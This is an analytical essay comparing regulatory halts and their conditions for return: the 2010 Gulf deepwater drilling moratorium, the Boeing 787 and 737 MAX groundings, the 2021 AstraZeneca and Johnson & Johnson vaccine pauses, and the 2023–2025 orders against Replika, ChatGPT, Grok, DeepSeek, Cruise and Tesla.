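On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the seabed for almost three months. On 28 May, Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells and barred new permits in water deeper than 500 feet, but let existing wells keep producing oil. The law allowed him to suspend drilling that threatened serious, irreparable or immediate harm to people, property or the environment.

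Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplies ships to deepwater rigs, sued along with other companies. Judge Martin Feldman of the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the order on 22 June in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). The safety report behind the order discussed the Deepwater Horizon but not the 33 other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. Outside experts had reviewed a draft that proposed a narrower halt, for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. The published summary implied that they supported the wider halt, but eight experts publicly said they did not. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until each met new safety rules.

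Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" A lawyer for an environmental group thought the comparison favoured the government. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, he said that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until someone found the cause.

Whether a failure in some members of a class justifies halting the rest depends on what they have in common. Aircraft of one model share a design, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. The rigs had different owners, crews and equipment, but they all relied on blowout preventers, which are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, partly by cutting the drill pipe. In one study, the cutting blades on three of six tested rigs failed to cut their samples. Feldman could not see how this justified a limit at 500 feet, and he was right about the depth,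 but a failure in half the tested rigs was still a good reason to check the others before they drilled further.

Salazar's best reason for stopping every rig was that the BP spill had tied up the ships, equipment and crews needed to respond to another one, so a second blowout, even one from a well-run rig, would have done more damage than usual. Feldman called this a "disturbing admission", but the shortage justified a halt until those resources were free again.

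### The second order and the appeal

On the day of the injunction, Salazar announced he would issue a new order. Six days later, one of his officials told drilling companies the same thing, and a lawyer who attended took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting. The second order came on 12 July. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), it was the same "in scope and substance" as the first but gave fuller reasons and more evidence.

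The government had appealed Feldman's injunction, but the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal in September because the May order no longer existed. The court therefore never decided whether the government could halt all deepwater drilling after one accident. Feldman found the Interior Department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed this in 2013 because his injunction had barred officials from enforcing the May order, not from issuing another.

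The companies won in court but gained almost nothing, since the threat of a second order discouraged them from drilling. The lawsuit probably improved the halt, though. The July order gave three reasons for stopping, which were to introduce new safety measures, develop ways to contain a blowout, and free up spill-response resources. It also allowed Salazar to lift the suspension early if officials dealt with these problems, and required them to report on progress by the end of October.

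Salazar ended the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. Under the Department of the Interior's *Decision Memorandum*, each company had to follow new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and its chief executive had to certify that it had. The company also had to show written, enforceable commitments that equipment to contain a blowout would be available promptly. Officials planned to inspect each rig before it resumed drilling. These conditions let the government judge companies separately, as Feldman had wanted.

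The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought it premature to lift the drilling moratorium because investigators had not yet established what caused the disaster (*Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, 2010). Salazar's new rules dealt with the *suspected* causes. Such rules are an acceptable basis for ending a halt if they cover every plausible cause or would contain the damage whatever the cause.

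### How many jobs did the moratorium cost?

*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (September 2010), a report by US government economists, estimated that the moratorium would temporarily reduce employment on the Gulf Coast by up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and cut drilling companies' spending by $1.8 billion over six months. The Interior Department had earlier estimated that 23,000 jobs would be lost, assuming that companies would dismiss all the affected rig workers, but most companies had kept their crews.

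The economist Joseph Mason was much more pessimistic, warning in July in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) that the second order could further cripple the Gulf economy. In September he estimated a loss of 19,536 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity, according to *New Study* (2010) by the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the oil industry. His jobs figure is 63% higher than the government's upper figure and 144% higher than its lower one, though the institute described it as 40 to 60% higher than the government's.

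Perez cites an even larger estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs, from a 2018 law journal article. This is hard to believe, because fewer than 10,000 people worked on the affected rigs and most kept their jobs. The same article notes that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, so the moratorium at most partly explains business failures after that date.

Employment records show little damage in the areas expected to suffer most. In the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that depended most on the industry, employment rose by 0.7% between April and July 2010, about the same as in the country as a whole. By mid-September, only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment insurance and giving the moratorium as a reason. That count leaves out self-employed people, who could not claim.

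Employment may have held up because BP and the government were spending billions of dollars on the clean-up, much of it in Louisiana. The economist Joseph Aldy found that employment and wages rose in the parishes most dependent on oil, but fell on parts of the Florida coast that had neither drilling nor much clean-up work. Resources for the Future's *What did the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and offshore drilling moratorium mean for the workforce* summarises his results. Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the moratorium and the clean-up. A parish could have lost drilling jobs and gained clean-up jobs, so his study does not rule out job losses from the moratorium.

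The government's estimate of job losses compared the moratorium with normal drilling, but the spill would almost certainly have slowed drilling anyway while companies and officials checked equipment. The estimate was therefore probably too high, as the government's economists acknowledged. Louisiana politicians also complained that the government had studied the costs only after imposing the moratorium, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*.

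Much of the lost oil production was only delayed. The government expected output to fall by 31,000 barrels a day in late 2010 and 82,000 a day in 2011, or about 33 million barrels. At an assumed price of $80 a barrel, that oil was worth $2.6 billion. Selling it a year later would cost about $130 million at an interest rate of 5%, one-twentieth of its full value.

The disaster eventually cost BP alone about $65 billion. Under the break-even rule, a halt that cost $1.8 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a similar disaster by 2.8 percentage points, and one that cost $5 billion would need a reduction of 7.7 points. Deepwater blowouts were rare, so the risk of another during those few months may not have been high enough to justify the halt. The case for the moratorium is stronger if it also made later drilling safer, but the government might have introduced the same safety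 rules without stopping every rig.

### The Boeing 787: back in service without a known cause

The Boeing 787 grounding was shorter and had clearer conditions for return. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. On 16 January, another battery failed during an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan. That day the FAA, the aviation regulator, ordered US airlines to stop flying the 787, and authorities elsewhere did the same.

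The FAA used an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), published in the Federal Register, required airlines to modify the battery system, or take other action that the FAA approved, "before further flight". The FAA found that the danger was likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Feldman had not found such a link between one failure and the whole class in the drilling case. The FAA skipped public consultation because of the danger but invited comments afterwards.

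Neither American nor Japanese investigators had found the cause by the time the 787 returned. Boeing and the FAA instead reviewed everything that might have caused the failures and designed three layers of protection, described in the Federal Register (2013):

1. Better insulation, drainage and charging controls made it less likely that a battery cell would fail.
2. More insulation between the cells made it less likely that one failure would spread.
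3. A sealed steel box with a pipe to the outside would carry heat and smoke out of the aircraft if a battery failed anyway.

The third layer mattered most because it would work regardless of what had started the fire. A directive requiring these changes took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding. The FAA estimated the cost at $464,678 per aircraft, or about $2.8 million for the six registered in the United States. That figure excludes what airlines and Boeing lost while the planes were grounded, which the FAA called a "significant economic burden" but did not quantify.

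The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire*, in November 2014. The NTSB attributed the fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which overheated and set off the cells next to it. According to FlightGlobal, it also criticised Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a failure and the FAA for not noticing the omission. If the FAA had waited for this report before letting the 787 fly again, the aircraft would have been grounded for 22 months instead of just over three.

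In January 2014, a cell in a modified battery overheated in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, but the damage did not spread to the other cells. The repair had made battery failures much less dangerous, though it had not eliminated them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a forecast of 15 crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling such a failure to the flight manual, but it did not ground the 737 MAX.

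In December, FAA staff estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA judged that its warning to pilots would keep the risk low enough while Boeing changed the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The forecast covered about 4,800 aircraft over 45 years and averaged one crash every three years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying at the time. If the risk was proportional to the size of the fleet, the chance of a crash in the next five months was about 1%. With a repair on the way, a regulator who believed that figure could reasonably have let the MAX keep flying.

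The FAA was wrong to believe its estimate. The MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, when the fleet was even smaller, which would have been extraordinarily bad luck if the estimate was right. The estimate also depended on nearly all pilots reacting correctly to a confusing set of alarms, and the Lion Air crew had just failed to regain control. The FAA should have treated that crash as evidence against its assumptions about pilots.

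On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China and Indonesia grounded the model the next day. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said its review had found no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States did the same a few hours later.

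China acted because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months. The FAA waited for data linking the accidents, which was too strict a standard for an emergency. It changed its mind after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. No MAX crashed during the two days between the Chinese and American orders, so the delay between December and March did more harm.

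### From emergency order to return

The FAA grounded the MAX under section 46105(c) of title 49 of the US Code. That section lets the agency issue orders without notice or the usual procedures if its head "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in aviation safety and needs immediate action. The agency must then begin a formal proceeding immediately and give it priority where practicable. An affected company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

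The power has a low threshold and, unlike an emergency pesticide suspension, no fixed expiry date. A fixed limit would suit aircraft less well, because they could return to service before they were repaired. But without a deadline, a regulator can let a halt continue without working to resolve it, so the duty to begin proceedings is important.

The MAX order barred US airlines from flying the aircraft and foreign airlines from flying it in US airspace. An order to stop can itself cause an accident if it takes effect at the wrong moment, but this one let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing, as Perez notes. The drilling order had a similar exception, which let crews continue until they could safely secure the well.

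The return to service took 20 months and had five stages:

1. **Halt.** The FAA stopped all flights on 13 March 2019.
2. **Investigation.** Accident investigators studied the two crashes, while the FAA and other regulators examined MCAS and how the FAA had come to approve it.
3. **Fix.** Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors instead of trusting one, and to stop it from repeatedly pushing the nose down against the pilot's efforts.
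4. **Validation.** FAA engineers and pilots tested the changes in simulators and in the air, and crews from several countries tried out the proposed training.
5. **Conditional return.** The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, but each aircraft first needed the new software, a sensor test and a test flight without passengers. Pilots also needed new training, including time in a simulator.

Reviewers found other faults too. Some wires ran so close together that a short circuit could have moved the tail and pushed the nose down. The wiring had not caused either crash, but the FAA required airlines to separate the wires before the MAX flew again. A halt can therefore prevent accidents unrelated to the original suspicion, as long as investigators look beyond the first fault they find.

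The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again before the final Ethiopian accident report came out in December 2022. Other authorities decided for themselves when the MAX was safe. The European Union let it return in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023, almost four years after China became the first major authority to ground it. These independent checks delayed the MAX's return, but they were valuable because the FAA had approved the original design and then kept it flying after the first crash.

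In January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of slower production. Much of this was due to the design fault, because Boeing would have had to repair the aircraft even without a grounding. The pandemic then cut demand for flights so sharply that a grounded aircraft cost an airline far less in mid-2020 than it had a year earlier.

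### The vaccine pauses of 2021

Pausing a vaccine was a harder choice because people who missed a dose could die of Covid-19. In March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported unusual blood clots, some in the brain, combined with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The patients had recently received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark paused its use on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March.

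Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, had received reports of seven cases of a rare blood clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. Though few, the cases were enough to suggest more than coincidence.

On 18 March the European Medicines Agency, which advises the EU on medicines, concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. It had counted 25 cases of the rare clotting conditions among about 20 million vaccinated people in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccinations the next day, after a four-day pause. On 7 April the agency concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect.

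Countries with much the same evidence made different choices. Britain never paused the AstraZeneca vaccine, but in April 2021 it advised offering people under 30 an alternative. Denmark paused the vaccine and never returned it to its main vaccination programme. Danish officials explained that they had the epidemic under control and could use other vaccines, so giving up AstraZeneca would do less harm there. A country with many infections and no substitute could reasonably have kept using it despite the same evidence of clots.

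Later research suggested that the early figures had understated the risk. In May 2021, Anton Pottegård and colleagues published a study based on health records, which include cases that doctors never report to regulators. They compared clotting rates among about 280,000 vaccinated people in Denmark and Norway with earlier rates in the general population, and found about 2.5 extra cases of clots in the brain's veins per 100,000 vaccinations. The estimate rested on a handful of cases, but it was far above the European Medicines Agency's first count.

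On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the United States after identifying six similar cases, one of them fatal, among more than 6.8 million doses. Vaccination sites across the country complied, although the agencies had not ordered them to. The agencies recommended the pause partly to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

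The pause ended after ten days. By then the agencies had confirmed 15 clotting cases, including three deaths, among about 8 million doses. All 15 patients were women, and the rate among women aged 18 to 49 was about 7 per million doses. Jessica MacNeil and colleagues, writing for the CDC, estimated that a million doses in this group would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19, with seven clotting cases expected. The vaccine returned with a warning about the risk to younger women.

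In May 2022, when other vaccines were plentiful, the FDA limited Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. The clotting side effect was the same, but the balance of benefit and risk had changed. A regulator that allows a product to return should therefore keep checking whether better alternatives have appeared.

### Did the pauses make people refuse vaccines?

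The pauses damaged the reputation of the individual vaccines. YouGov, a polling company, found that the share of French people who considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe rose from 43% in February 2021 to 61% after the suspensions. In Germany it rose from 40% to 55%. In Britain, which never paused its use, 77% still considered it safe. In YouGov's US polling, the share who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% after the pause.

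These polls compare opinion before and after the pause, so they cannot separate its effect from that of the news about clots. The British comparison helps a little, because people there heard about the clots too. But Britain had helped to develop the vaccine, and French and German politicians had criticised it before anyone reported a clot.

General willingness to get vaccinated held up better. Kim Sønderskov and colleagues surveyed Danes before and after their country's suspension and found that willingness to take a Covid-19 vaccine did not fall. In the United States, the health research organisation KFF found that the share of adults who had received a vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible rose from 61% in March to 64% in April. Many people seem to have lost confidence in one brand without giving up on vaccination. These surveys could still miss a small group who changed their minds,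 and even 1% of a large country's population is millions of people.

It is unclear from vaccination figures whether the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations put people off getting vaccinated. Daily doses in the United States peaked around the time of the pause and then fell, which critics took as proof that it had. But by mid-April many of the keenest people had already had their first dose, and a contaminated batch at a Baltimore factory had cut supplies of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. To isolate the effect of the pause, researchers would need to compare similar places that kept using the vaccine, and there were none within the United States.

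Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in which they showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a new vaccine. Open statements about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. The researchers measured stated intentions rather than actual vaccinations, but their results are a good argument against hiding a risk to protect confidence.

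Davide Faranda and colleagues (2021) modelled the spread of the virus to estimate the deaths from pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine in France and Italy. They concluded that interrupting vaccination would kill far more people than the clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about side effects, but described their figures as rough estimates. The result also depends on how long people wait for missed doses, and most people whose appointments fell in a four-day pause could be vaccinated soon afterwards.

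### Stopping too late and stopping without need

The FAA's handling of the MAX is the clearest case of stopping too late. The agency had its crash forecast 97 days before the Ethiopian crash, and grounding the aircraft then would have saved the 157 people on board. An earlier grounding might also have cost Boeing less, since the company eventually had to stop and repair the fleet anyway, and the second crash led to more compensation claims and made regulators more suspicious.

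Showing that a halt was unnecessary is much harder. No other deepwater rig blew out during the 2010 moratorium, but that would be true whether the moratorium prevented a blowout or none would have happened anyway. The vaccine pauses responded to real clots, but critics can still argue that regulators should have kept using the vaccines with warnings to doctors and age restrictions, as Britain did with AstraZeneca. That approach would probably have been better in countries with many infections and few other vaccines.

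Officials have a reason to be too cautious. If they halt something too late, they face grieving families and public hearings, whereas after a needless halt they face angry companies but can always say that they might have prevented something worse. This incentive did not make the FAA cautious enough in 2018. A needless vaccine pause can also kill people, but nobody can identify which Covid-19 patients would have lived without the pause.

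Some costs of a halt can be counted directly, such as repairs to a battery, wages for idle crews and cancelled appointments. Estimating lost jobs, lost confidence and the harm prevented requires a comparison with what would have happened without the halt. For the MAX, the FAA's December forecast implies that the fleet of early 2019 would have had only about a 1 in 20 chance of a crash if it had kept flying during the 20 months it was grounded. At the rate of the actual record, two crashes in 22 months of service, there would have been about two more. That estimate is probably too high, because pilots had learned about MCAS and Boeing was working on a repair, but the forecast is hard to believe after two crashes. Any estimate of the lives saved depends mostly on the crash risk assumed between these two figures.

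Regulators could make these comparisons easier by recording employment, prices or public confidence before a halt takes effect. Where safety allows, they could also lift the halt in some places a week or two before others, so that researchers can compare the two groups. If American states had resumed the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on different, randomly chosen dates, researchers would know far more about whether a longer pause makes people less willing to be vaccinated.

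## The first orders against AI products, 2023 to 2025

When regulators first ordered AI products to stop, in early 2023, they had no law written for the purpose. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft, so privacy authorities used data protection law. California used its permit rules for driverless cars. Officials could act quickly under these existing rules, but only against faults that privacy or vehicle law covered.

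### Replika: a privacy order that closed a chatbot

Replika, made by the US company Luka, is a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit data processing temporarily or permanently. The order closed Replika in Italy because processing includes collecting, storing and using data, and a chatbot cannot talk to people without doing these things.

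The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) relied mostly on evidence from outside the authority. It cited press reports of tests in which Replika gave children completely unsuitable replies, and app store reviews that complained of sexual content. The authority also found that Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were under age. The order identified no child whom Replika had harmed, so the danger to children was suspected rather than proven, although the missing age check was an existing fault.

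Luka had no hearing before the order took effect. The Garante's president signed it alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, and it would have lapsed unless the authority's panel ratified it within 30 days. Ratification lets the panel correct a hasty president, but it gives the company no chance to respond. Once the order was in force, Luka could reply within 20 days or appeal to a court.

Luka blocked Italian users. On 31 March and again on 26 April, it asked the Garante to lift the order. A later decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), mentions a hearing on 31 May, 118 days after the order. That is a long wait by the standard the US Supreme Court set in the case of the racehorse trainer John Barchi.

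On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. Among other things, Luka had to show users a better privacy notice, ask their age when they registered, and stop rejected children from immediately trying again with a different date of birth. In July, Luka told the authority that it had met all six.

In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the violations it had alleged in 2023 had occurred and that Replika's age checks were still deficient in several ways, according to its press release *AI* (2025). Luka appealed. The finding of fault came 26 months after the suspension, and it suggests that the conditions for Replika's return were too weak. They required Luka to install age checks but set no standard for how many children the checks had to keep out.

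### ChatGPT: blocked in March and back in April

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, soon fixed the fault, but on 30 March the Garante ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante used the same GDPR power as for Replika, again without holding a hearing first.

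The leak was already over, so it could not justify an emergency order by itself. The authority relied on four other problems, summarised in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). It alleged that OpenAI did not properly tell people it was using their data, had no valid legal basis for training its models on that data, gave out inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. These alleged breaches continued every day, but ChatGPT had been available for four months, and the authority could probably have given OpenAI's lawyers a few days to respond.

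OpenAI blocked access from Italy, which protected people there as users but did less to protect their personal data. OpenAI had trained its models on web pages that included information about Italians, and someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Rome.

The later hearing came much faster than Luka's. The Garante's panel met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April, six days after the order. On 11 April it set nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the block lifted. These covered:

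- a public explanation of how OpenAI used personal data for training
- a privacy notice that users would see before registering
- a new legal basis for training on users' data, either consent or OpenAI's legitimate interest
- ways for people to object to this use, and to have false information about them corrected or deleted
- an age gate that turned away anyone who gave an age under 18

The other two conditions had later deadlines. By 15 May, OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign about its use of personal data, and by 31 May it had to submit a plan for stronger age checks.

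Splitting the conditions this way was sensible, because OpenAI could fix the simplest problems and resume service while it worked on the harder ones. But it also left the Garante with less leverage over the harder problems. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements for the campaign, and the Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). On the same day, OpenAI wrote to the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions. The letter, as summarised in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), shows that it had not fully done so. The new age gate admitted users aged 13 to 17 who said that a parent had agreed. OpenAI was also still researching how to correct false information about people, although those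 people could send it requests. The Garante welcomed the progress and continued its investigation. Accepting an imperfect fix was reasonable for a privacy notice, but a regulator should not rely on a company's own letter when the fault could kill people.

The 29-day block disrupted the work of people who used ChatGPT in their jobs. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools to bypass internet blocks. A national block on an online service therefore loses some of its effect within days, and most of the harm falls on law-abiding users.

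### The fine that did not survive

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 because the Garante was no longer the right authority to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cases that affect several countries. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base.

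The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court replied that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision. The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, including whether the company had broken the law. The annulment therefore does not show that the 2023 block was wrong.

The court also noted that any national authority may still take urgent provisional measures to protect people. Article 66 of the GDPR limits such measures to the authority's own territory and to three months. If Italy blocked ChatGPT again in an emergency, the order would have an end date, unlike the one in 2023.

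The block did more than the fine to change ChatGPT. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum, credits the block with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age checks. OpenAI introduced these within weeks of the block, which supports that view. OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway as other European authorities opened investigations, but it would have had less reason to hurry.

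### Ireland goes to court over Grok's training data

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) used a different procedure against X, the social network formerly called Twitter. From May 2024, X used public posts by people in the EU to train Grok, a chatbot from its sister company xAI. In August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

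The court never had to decide the case, because X's lawyers agreed on 8 August to suspend the use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended in September, when X made that commitment permanent. Applying to a court takes longer than signing an order, but it gave X a chance to respond before anyone imposed a halt, and it led to a settlement within weeks.

The data had already been used by the time the DPC went to court. The agreement restricted X's use of particular posts but did not withdraw Grok or any model already trained on them. xAI released a new version of Grok, Grok-2, five days after X first agreed to stop using the data. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

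The DPC had acted earlier with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, persuading it in June 2024 to pause its plan to train models on European users' public posts. Meta started training almost a year later, with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. An authority that stops training before it begins does not have to work out how to remove people's data from a finished model.

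### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot had been downloaded millions of times within days. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked its Chinese operators what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

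The danger was suspected, and the companies' refusal to answer properly was also a reason to act, just as missing information is a reason for a clinical hold. But a halt on this basis can last indefinitely if the company never cooperates. Italy's ban was still in force in March 2026, more than a year after it was imposed, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary.

In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek agreed to suspend its service while it made the changes that Korean privacy law required, as the Personal Information Protection Commission had recommended. New downloads stopped on 15 February 2025. Existing users could keep using the app and anyone could still use the website, but the commission advised against entering personal information.

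During the pause, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. A firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had received what users typed into the chatbot. The suspected harm had therefore already occurred. DeepSeek stopped sending messages to that firm and rewrote its privacy policy. The commission told it to have the messages already sent destroyed. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, after ten weeks.

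The Korean approach left existing users exposed while the commission investigated, but it produced facts and changes that the Italian ban did not. A company has more reason to cooperate when it can see a way to return to the market, though this only works if the company wants to return.

Neither measure could withdraw the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and other companies soon offered it on their own servers. An Italian who could not download DeepSeek's app could use the same model through an American website, or run a smaller version at home. This was tolerable for a privacy authority, because those users' data no longer went to DeepSeek. But the measures would have been useless if the concern had been something dangerous the model could do.

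### Cruise: a collision and an incomplete account of it

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

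On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a human driver. The order took effect immediately and had no end date. The main reasons the DMV gave were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

The second reason concerned a meeting the day after the collision. The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before it dragged the woman. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and obtained the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from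 seeing the end.

The harm had already occurred, and a repeat was plausible because every car ran the same software. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to correct the fault. It estimated that, without the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the fault alone might not have justified a long suspension once Cruise had fixed it.

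The incomplete account was harder to put right than the driving fault. Regulators rely on companies to report what their cars do, so a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash casts doubt on its other safety data too. A regulator can reasonably suspend a company for this even if the original fault turns out to be small. It should state this reason separately, as the DMV did, because new software can correct a driving fault, but a company that has misled its regulator may need new managers or outside checks on its reports before it can return.

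The suspension covered Cruise's driverless service in California. The company could still test there with a human at the wheel, and the DMV had no authority over its driverless cars in other states. Cruise took those off the road voluntarily two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. A year later Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

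General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was probably not the only cause. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, so the temporary suspension became permanent in practice.

### Tesla: two million cars recalled without leaving the road

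In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over Autosteer, a feature that keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had investigated crashes for more than two years and concluded that Tesla did not do enough to make drivers pay attention. Tesla disagreed but carried out the recall.

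Nobody had to return a car because Tesla made the changes through a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and temporarily barred drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. Every car stayed on the road and Autosteer remained available, so this was a repair rather than a suspension.

The harm was well established. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system had apparently played a part. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued after the update. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

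A software recall costs little and reaches millions of cars within weeks, while taking two million cars off the road would have stranded their owners over a fault in one optional feature. Tesla could instead have switched Autosteer off by software until NHTSA had tested the new warnings. Owners could still have driven their cars without that convenience, and the response would have been closer to how regulators handled the Boeing 737 MAX.

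Cruise lost its permits after one serious injury, while Tesla kept Autosteer running after 13 fatal crashes. Tesla's cars had driven far more miles, so these totals do not show which system was more dangerous. The main difference was legal. Cruise's driverless cars needed a permit, which the DMV could suspend in a day, while Autosteer needed none because the human was legally driving. To force a recall, NHTSA would first have had to let Tesla contest its findings, and a dispute could then have gone to court.

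### Dangers outside privacy and vehicle law

Suppose a chatbot gives its users workable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A European privacy authority might be able to block it on privacy grounds, because large models are nearly always trained on some personal data. But the conditions for lifting the block would have to address the privacy problem. Once the company had published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training, the authority would have little basis for keeping the chatbot offline. The chatbot would then return, still able to give the same instructions.

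Using privacy law for such a purpose would also make the hearing less useful. The company would argue about privacy notices, and no judge would test the evidence about the virus, which was the officials' real concern. For an order to state its real reason, the law needs a trigger that covers the suspected danger.

Authorities find it even harder to act against models that a company uses only on its own premises, because these models have no public users to complain and need no road permit. A privacy authority could act if it learned that someone had trained such a model unlawfully on Europeans' data, but it might never learn that the model exists. In June 2026 the US government used export control, another power created for a different purpose, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

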